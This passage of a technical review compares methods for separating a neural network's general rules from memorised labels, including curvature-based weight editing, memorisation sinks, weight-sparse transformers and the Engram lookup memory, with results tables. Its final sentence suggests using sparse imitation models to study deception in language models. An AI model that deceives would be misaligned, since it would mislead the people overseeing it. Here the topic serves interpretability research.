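4. Keep the parts with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

If the λ's are 3 and 1 and the μ's are 4 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first part, and a threshold of 75% keeps the first two. K-FAC draws the labels for calculating G from the network's own predictions, so it doesn't need the correct answers.

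In the experiment closest to Liu and Lu's, Merullo and colleagues used an image classifier trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. They edited its first and last blocks of neurons and compared the result with that of a simpler edit that keeps only the largest singular values.

| | Noisy images given their training label | Noisy images given their true label | Accuracy on new images |
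|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Singular-value edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The same kind of network trained without noise reached 77.2% on new images, so the curvature edit recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that splitting weights can remove memorised labels and reveal more of what the network has learned, without needing a theory of what makes a picture show a cat. But 10% noise is much lower than Liu and Lu's 80%, and the classifier was already fairly accurate before the edit.

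### Recitation, reasoning and arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues also edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training text is public. They collected passages the model could continue word for word, and a separate set of historical quotations. They compared their edit with Balanced Subnet, an earlier method that uses a list of texts the model should forget to learn which individual weights to delete. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

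| | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit suppressed untargeted quotations far better than Balanced Subnet did. However, keeping only the largest singular values worked about as well in this model, so curvature added little. In the one-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit did better on quotations (27.7% against 39.6%). Merullo and colleagues also used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, so the full procedure was not label-free.

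The effects on other skills varied widely:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model mostly retained common facts, but its accuracy on rarer ones, such as the names of companies' chief executives, fell by as much as 78%. In one word problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

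The edit damaged addition more than factual recall. This is the most awkward result for anyone who wants to extract a general rule, because addition is about as general as a rule can be. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that little other text uses. The second explanation fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that 28 neurons in one layer of another model do much of its addition. Low average curvature shows that a direction matters little for the text used to measure it, so a rarely used rule would look the same as a memorised passage.

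Curvature is also a poor guide to the memorisation of single examples. The 2026 paper *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* studies image generators and measures curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights. It reports that curvature can indicate when a generator starts to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular training image.

### Curvature on false sums

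In Liu and Lu's networks, addition would not be a rare skill, because every sum in the table follows the same rule, so the curvature edit would avoid the problem it has with arithmetic in language models. But it could distinguish almost nothing in the network's incoming weights. Each number appears equally often in the complete addition table, so table A gives the same strength to every wave and to every other list of weights that adds up to zero. The edit could still distinguish between combinations of neurons, but not between frequencies within a neuron.

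The outgoing weights should work better. If the network treats all answers alike, shifting the first number by one shifts all its scores by one place. Table G then has waves as its main directions, for the same reason that the addition table does. The edit could therefore represent the rule without anyone specifying waves. Activity patterns that only a few sums produce would have low curvature, so the edit would remove them.

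This reasoning is least reliable at high noise. A network with 1,025 neurons has at most 1,025 independent directions of activity for about 5,100 false labels, so the memorised examples must share directions. These shared directions could be as sharply curved as those of the rule. Calculating both tables from sums outside the training set might help, and the method allows this because it needs no correct answers. Directions that matter only for memorised sums should then look flatter. Repeating the edit at noise ratios from 10% to 80% would show where it stops working.

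### The interaction basis

The interaction basis uses nearly the same two tables to remove weights and directions that make no difference. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that many different settings of the weights can compute the same function, which they call degeneracy. They identify three sources of it:

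- some activities in a layer are always a fixed combination of others
- some changes to a layer never affect the output
- some ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs

Each neuron in Liu and Lu's networks responds to u[a] + v[b], so adding a constant to every entry of u and subtracting it from every entry of v doesn't change the neuron's response. The constant can be different for each neuron. A researcher comparing the weights of two networks could mistake these differences for meaningful ones.

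Directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss can interact. If the loss is x²y² and both weights start at zero, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. So we can't always count these directions separately.

To build the basis, the method finds the directions in which a layer's activity varies, drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest so that they vary equally. It then rotates them to line up with the directions that most affect the output and drops any that have no effect. Except in a few cases, the new basis does not depend on how the neurons were arranged in the original network.

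Of the tools in this section, only a version of this one has a published test on modular addition. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) measured each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. In a transformer trained on modular addition, their method isolated the directions relevant to the computation better than principal components did, but its directions were only about as easy to interpret as those components. In two small language models, including GPT-2 small, it gave no substantial improvement.

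The test did not involve separating a rule from false labels, and the method is not designed for that. It keeps every direction that affects the output, including those that produce memorised labels. The wave solution should fit the method's assumptions, since it needs no more directions than there are neurons and they can all be active at once. To extract the rule, a researcher would need a further step, such as looking for groups of directions that interact little with the rest, as Bushnaq and colleagues propose for finding modules. This would succeed if one group got unseen sums right and another reproduced the false labels, but mixing inside neurons makes such a clean division unlikely.

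### Looking for neurons that recur

Martinelli, Simsek and colleagues introduced Expand-and-Cluster in 2023 to recover a network's weights from its inputs and outputs alone. They train several larger networks, called students, to imitate the target network, then group the students' neurons by their incoming weights and keep the groups that recur across students. In their tests, this recovered the target's weights with less than 10% more neurons than the target.

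Several students are needed because each one has more neurons than the function requires. Some of the surplus neurons become copies of useful ones. Others have effects that cancel out, so their incoming weights can point in almost any direction, and in a single student they can look just like necessary neurons. In another student, trained from different random weights, the necessary neurons reappear, but the ones whose effects cancel out usually point in different directions.

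The method does not appear to have been used on modular addition with false labels, and in its original form it would probably not separate the rule from the memorised false answers. A student that imitates the target perfectly also imitates its false answers, so the recurring neurons would include those the target uses to produce them. A variant might train several networks on the same addition table, each with different random false labels. The networks would share the rule but not the memorised answers, so only the rule should recur.

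The difficulty is that the rule requires only the evenly spread phases that He and colleagues found at each frequency. For squaring neurons with shared incoming weights, phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees give the same total as phases of 40, 160 and 280. Two networks could therefore learn the same rule and have no neurons in common. Grouping neurons by frequency instead of by their exact weights would reveal the similarity, but a researcher would already have to know about the waves.

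## Training networks to keep rules and memorised cases apart

Liu and Lu think that fully separating a rule from memorised cases will probably take new training methods, or architectures with "explicit function separation". Several candidates exist. One slows a language model by less than 3%, and another needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training. They all act during training, so they do little for networks that are already trained.

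### What ordinary regularisation does

Regularisation is any method that discourages a network from fitting its training set too closely. Doshi and colleagues tested weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm (rescaling each neuron's activity) on modular addition with false labels. The outcome depended on the strength of regularisation, the share of false labels and the amount of training data.

| Outcome | Reproduces false labels | Gets unseen sums right | Typical conditions |
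|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No regularisation |
| Partial inversion | Some | Yes | Some regularisation, or plenty of data |
| Full inversion | No | Yes | Stronger regularisation |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | Very many false labels, or very little data |
| Forgetting or confusion | No | No | Very strong weight decay or dropout |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. With 35% of the labels randomised, full inversion gives about 65% training accuracy and 100% test accuracy. The network answers the falsely labelled sums correctly, but these answers count as errors because they don't match the labels. A list of its training errors would therefore be a list of the false labels. The networks first fitted all the training labels and learned the rule, then stopped fitting the false ones, so training accuracy suddenly fell.

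Weight decay and dropout worked by turning nearly all the irregular neurons, which had held the false labels, into periodic ones. BatchNorm left the irregular neurons in place and turned down their output. It replaces a neuron's activity h with

γ · (h − average)/(standard deviation) + β

where training sets γ and β separately for each neuron. Periodic neurons ended up with larger γ than irregular ones. Since no one had to know about waves to get these values, γ might be a useful score for picking neurons when the rule is unknown, though it would share the limits of every method that keeps or drops whole neurons. BatchNorm was also not the only influence here, because training on small batches of examples discouraged memorisation by itself.

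Regularisation's main drawback is that it removes memorised cases instead of storing them elsewhere. That is fine for false labels, but a network also has to memorise true exceptions, such as the past tense of "go", and weight decay doesn't distinguish between the two. Weight decay also needs tuning. Liu and Lu used it by default, and their wider networks still reproduced the false labels. In Doshi and colleagues' squaring networks, very strong weight decay eventually shrank the weights so much that the network lost the rule it had learned.

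### Neurons set aside for memorised text

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tested how well memorised text can be removed after training. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 other stories, then looked for the neurons responsible and deleted them. This damaged the model's general ability more than removing memorised strings of random tokens did. They think a model memorises a natural story using features it needs for every story. Random strings are more like false labels, so ordinary text may be harder to separate than Liu and Lu's sums.

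Ghosal and colleagues tried to separate memorisation from general rules by letting repeated text change only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text change only the rest, the general neurons. This failed in two ways. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model predicted new stories less well. Deleting the memorisation neurons also harmed the model, because the general neurons had come to depend on them. For example, if a score should be 5 and the memorisation neurons happen to add 2 on ordinary text, the general neurons learn to add only the remaining 3, so the score falls to 3 when the memorisation neurons are deleted.

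The method trains the shared neurons on every text but gives each text its own selection of extra neurons, called memorisation sinks. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, 700 would be shared and 300 would be sinks. Each text's identification number determines which 90 sinks are active, so the same 90 are active whenever the text is repeated. On average, about 27 of those 90 would also be active for another text.

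Between repetitions of a story, other stories tend to overwrite its details in the shared neurons. The details fade less from the sinks, because each sink is active for fewer stories, so they accumulate there. Each sink is off for most of the training text, so the shared neurons can't come to depend on it. After training, all the sinks are deleted.

In the small experiment, the model without its sinks predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose to roughly two thirds of the loss expected from a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on general text. Under ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the models then predicted new stories about as well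 as or better than models that had seen each story only once.

The method reduces accuracy only slightly, but it leaves some memorisation behind, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether deliberate attacks could still extract the text. Smaller models lost more of their general ability. The training program also has to identify repeated text. The method still worked when 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but much less well at 50%. It is better at discarding memorised text than at using it, because the model couldn't determine which sinks to switch on for a new question.

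Modular addition would suit this design because each pair of numbers can serve as its own identification number. Researchers could apply it without knowing which labels are false or that the rule consists of waves. The sinks might also fit the true sums, leaving the shared neurons with little to learn from. Ghosal and colleagues tested the design only on text.

### Networks with few connections

Researchers can also give a network too few connections to spread anything widely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by researchers at OpenAI, describes small language models, trained on Python code, with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer.

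The OpenAI researchers looked for the smallest circuit behind each of 20 simple choices. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

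Such a circuit can be simple enough for researchers to predict the model's mistakes from it. Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

The sparse models are more legible, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both prediction and legibility, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models like this are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that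 researchers can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

These circuits are for simple rules, and their size doesn't show whether memorised cases are stored elsewhere in the network. Limiting the number of connections could even favour memorisation. For P = 113, a neuron made of three pure waves has 339 nonzero weights, while a squaring neuron in a lookup table has only three. The wave solution uses far fewer neurons, so it could still need fewer connections in total, but a limit this strict might prevent the network from forming waves.

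### A lookup table beside the network

Much of what a language model memorises consists of names and set phrases. An ordinary transformer has to reconstruct these layer by layer, and in one example it took six layers to get from "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a separate memory called Engram, which works as follows:

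1. Take the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Use fixed formulas to turn each group into eight row numbers, and read those rows from eight large tables. Two phrases may share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
3. Join the rows into one list, and calculate a key k and a value v from it.
4. Compare the key with the model's current activity h, which reflects the wider context. After rescaling both to a standard size, calculate α = σ(h · k/√d), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
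5. Add α · v to the activity.

The gate α lets the model ignore a memory that doesn't fit the context. Small changes in the cosine similarity between h and k have a large effect on the gate, because d is 2,560 in the main model. Ignoring any learned scaling, a similarity of 0.05 gives a gate of about 0.93, and −0.05 gives about 0.07. In the examples Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

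Researchers compared two mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only a few of their many blocks of neurons. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one, a memory with 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the blocks.

| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
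| Reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly for a memory, the largest of these gains was in reasoning. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to reconstruct phrases. Layer 5 of the model with the memory was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it. In smaller models, the best split gave the memory 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token. The rest went to blocks of neurons.

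The memory also slows the model very little. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from its ordinary memory. Adding a table with 100 billion parameters reduced speed by at most 2.8%. The Chinese company DeepSeek, where most of these researchers work, has since put Engram into a released model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model has 196 billion lookup parameters and 552 billion others. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies similar layers in a Qwen model.

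When Cheng and colleagues switched the memory off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This suggests a division of labour, but the rest of the model had trained with the memory present, so some of the loss could come from the same kind of dependence that spoiled Ghosal and colleagues' first attempt. The design also leaves the division incomplete, because the tables can store any pattern of two or three tokens, including bits of grammar, and the neurons can still memorise longer passages.

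On modular addition, each pair of numbers would have its own row in the table, so the table could store every training label, correct or not. Cheng and colleagues trained their tables without weight decay and at five times the usual learning rate. With those settings, the table might fit the whole training set before the neurons had learned to add. Giving a network a separate place for memorised cases is therefore not enough to make it learn the rule.

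### When one network can do both

It is not obvious that good performance requires any separation. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden list w of the same length defines the rule. Each training input gets one of two kinds of label:

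- with probability 1 − ε, a rule label, which is +1 if w · x is positive and −1 otherwise
- with probability ε, a fact label, which is +1 or −1 at random

The training data don't mark which labels are facts, and they look exactly like data in which a share ε/2 of the labels is wrong. But here the network is scored on reproducing the fact labels of the training inputs as well as on predicting rule labels for new inputs.

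A linear classifier can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts, because if its weights match the rule perfectly, it gets half of the facts wrong. Farné and colleagues consider very wide networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. When the input dimension d is large, two different inputs are almost unrelated, and only two properties of the activation function matter. The first, μ₁, measures its linear part, which the network uses to represent the rule. The second, μ⋆, measures the remaining nonlinear part, which acts like a separate feature for each training example and lets the network memorise whatever the rule doesn't explain. A new input hardly activates these features, so the memorised facts don't directly affect the network's answer.

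They do have an indirect effect. The private features absorb part of every label, including the rule labels, which affects the rule in the same way as a penalty on large weights. If λ is the strength of the actual penalty and the loss is squared error, the network learns the rule best when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

or when λ is close to zero, if μ⋆² alone is already larger than the right-hand side. With μ₁ = 1 and 10% facts, the right-hand side is 0.94.

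| μ⋆² | Best λ for the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | Learns the rule as well as possible, but forgets some facts |
| 0.94 | Close to 0 | Learns the rule as well as possible and keeps all the facts |
| 2 | Close to 0 | Keeps all the facts, but learns the rule less well |

One network can therefore learn the rule and memorise the facts as well as this kind of network can do either, if its activation function has the right balance. That balance depends on the share of facts. The right-hand side rises to 5.3 at 50% facts and 38 at 80%, so a network with many exceptions needs a much more nonlinear activation function. With the hinge loss, another common loss, the best setting for the rule always loses some facts.

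When 10% of the training examples were facts and there were about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest error on new inputs was 20.8% with squared loss and 20.3% with hinge loss and ReLU, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. Once there is enough data, a hundredfold increase in examples cuts these networks' error to a tenth, but cuts the lowest possible error to a hundredth. With squared loss, this disadvantage remains even when the network gives up the facts, so memorisation isn't the cause. It is not yet known whether a network that also trains its first layer could reduce its error faster as data increases and still keep the facts.

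### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Farné and colleagues also tested real images from CIFAR10. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts to memorise were random labels given to automobiles. With fixed features, the trade-off remained, as the theory predicts.

They then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 automobiles with random labels. After training, they froze everything except the output weights and refitted those with penalties of different strengths. With a random two-layer network, the output weights that best separated cats from dogs in new images gave the wrong label to a substantial share of the automobiles. Training the two layers improved both results but didn't fully remove the trade-off. In a trained four-layer network with about as many parameters, the output weights that were best for cats and dogs still gave every automobile its random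 label.

This is good evidence that a trained network can memorise facts without losing the rule. But the task is easier with these images than in the mathematical model, because automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs. The network could first recognise the kind of image and then use what it had memorised. Liu and Lu's falsely labelled sums, by contrast, look like all the others. A harder test would give random labels to some of the cats and dogs.

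### Accuracy and legibility

Networks don't always need separation to be accurate. The four-layer network was accurate without it, and Doshi and colleagues' networks reproduced the false labels while still getting nearly all unseen sums right. But separation can help. Engram improved scores with the same number of parameters, and Liu and Lu's networks at 80% noise got many unseen sums wrong until filtration removed what interfered with the rule.

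To check a rule or delete a private document from a model, someone has to know which part of the network to inspect or remove. Perfect scores on both rules and facts don't make a network legible in this way. In the four-layer network, the same output weights produce the answers for cats, dogs and automobiles, and the scores don't show how the network tells a cat from a dog. Even in the mathematical model, one can identify the part that carries the rule only because Farné and colleagues chose a linear rule.

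### Networks that already exist

Using any of these designs on an existing model would normally mean retraining it, which requires the original data and most of the original compute. Regularisation might be an exception. Doshi and colleagues' networks stopped reproducing the false labels in their training data after they had learned the rule, so further training with weight decay might have the same effect on a finished network. But their experiments used weight decay from the start, and further training would still need the training set.

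As another workaround, the OpenAI researchers trained a weight-sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary model layer by layer, together with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the ordinary model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

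Two edits in a four-layer model are only a first step, and they don't show that the sparse model reaches its answers the same way the ordinary one does. Training a sparse model to imitate a large model on all its training text would also take too much compute. The researchers suggest training the sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour instead, such as deception.
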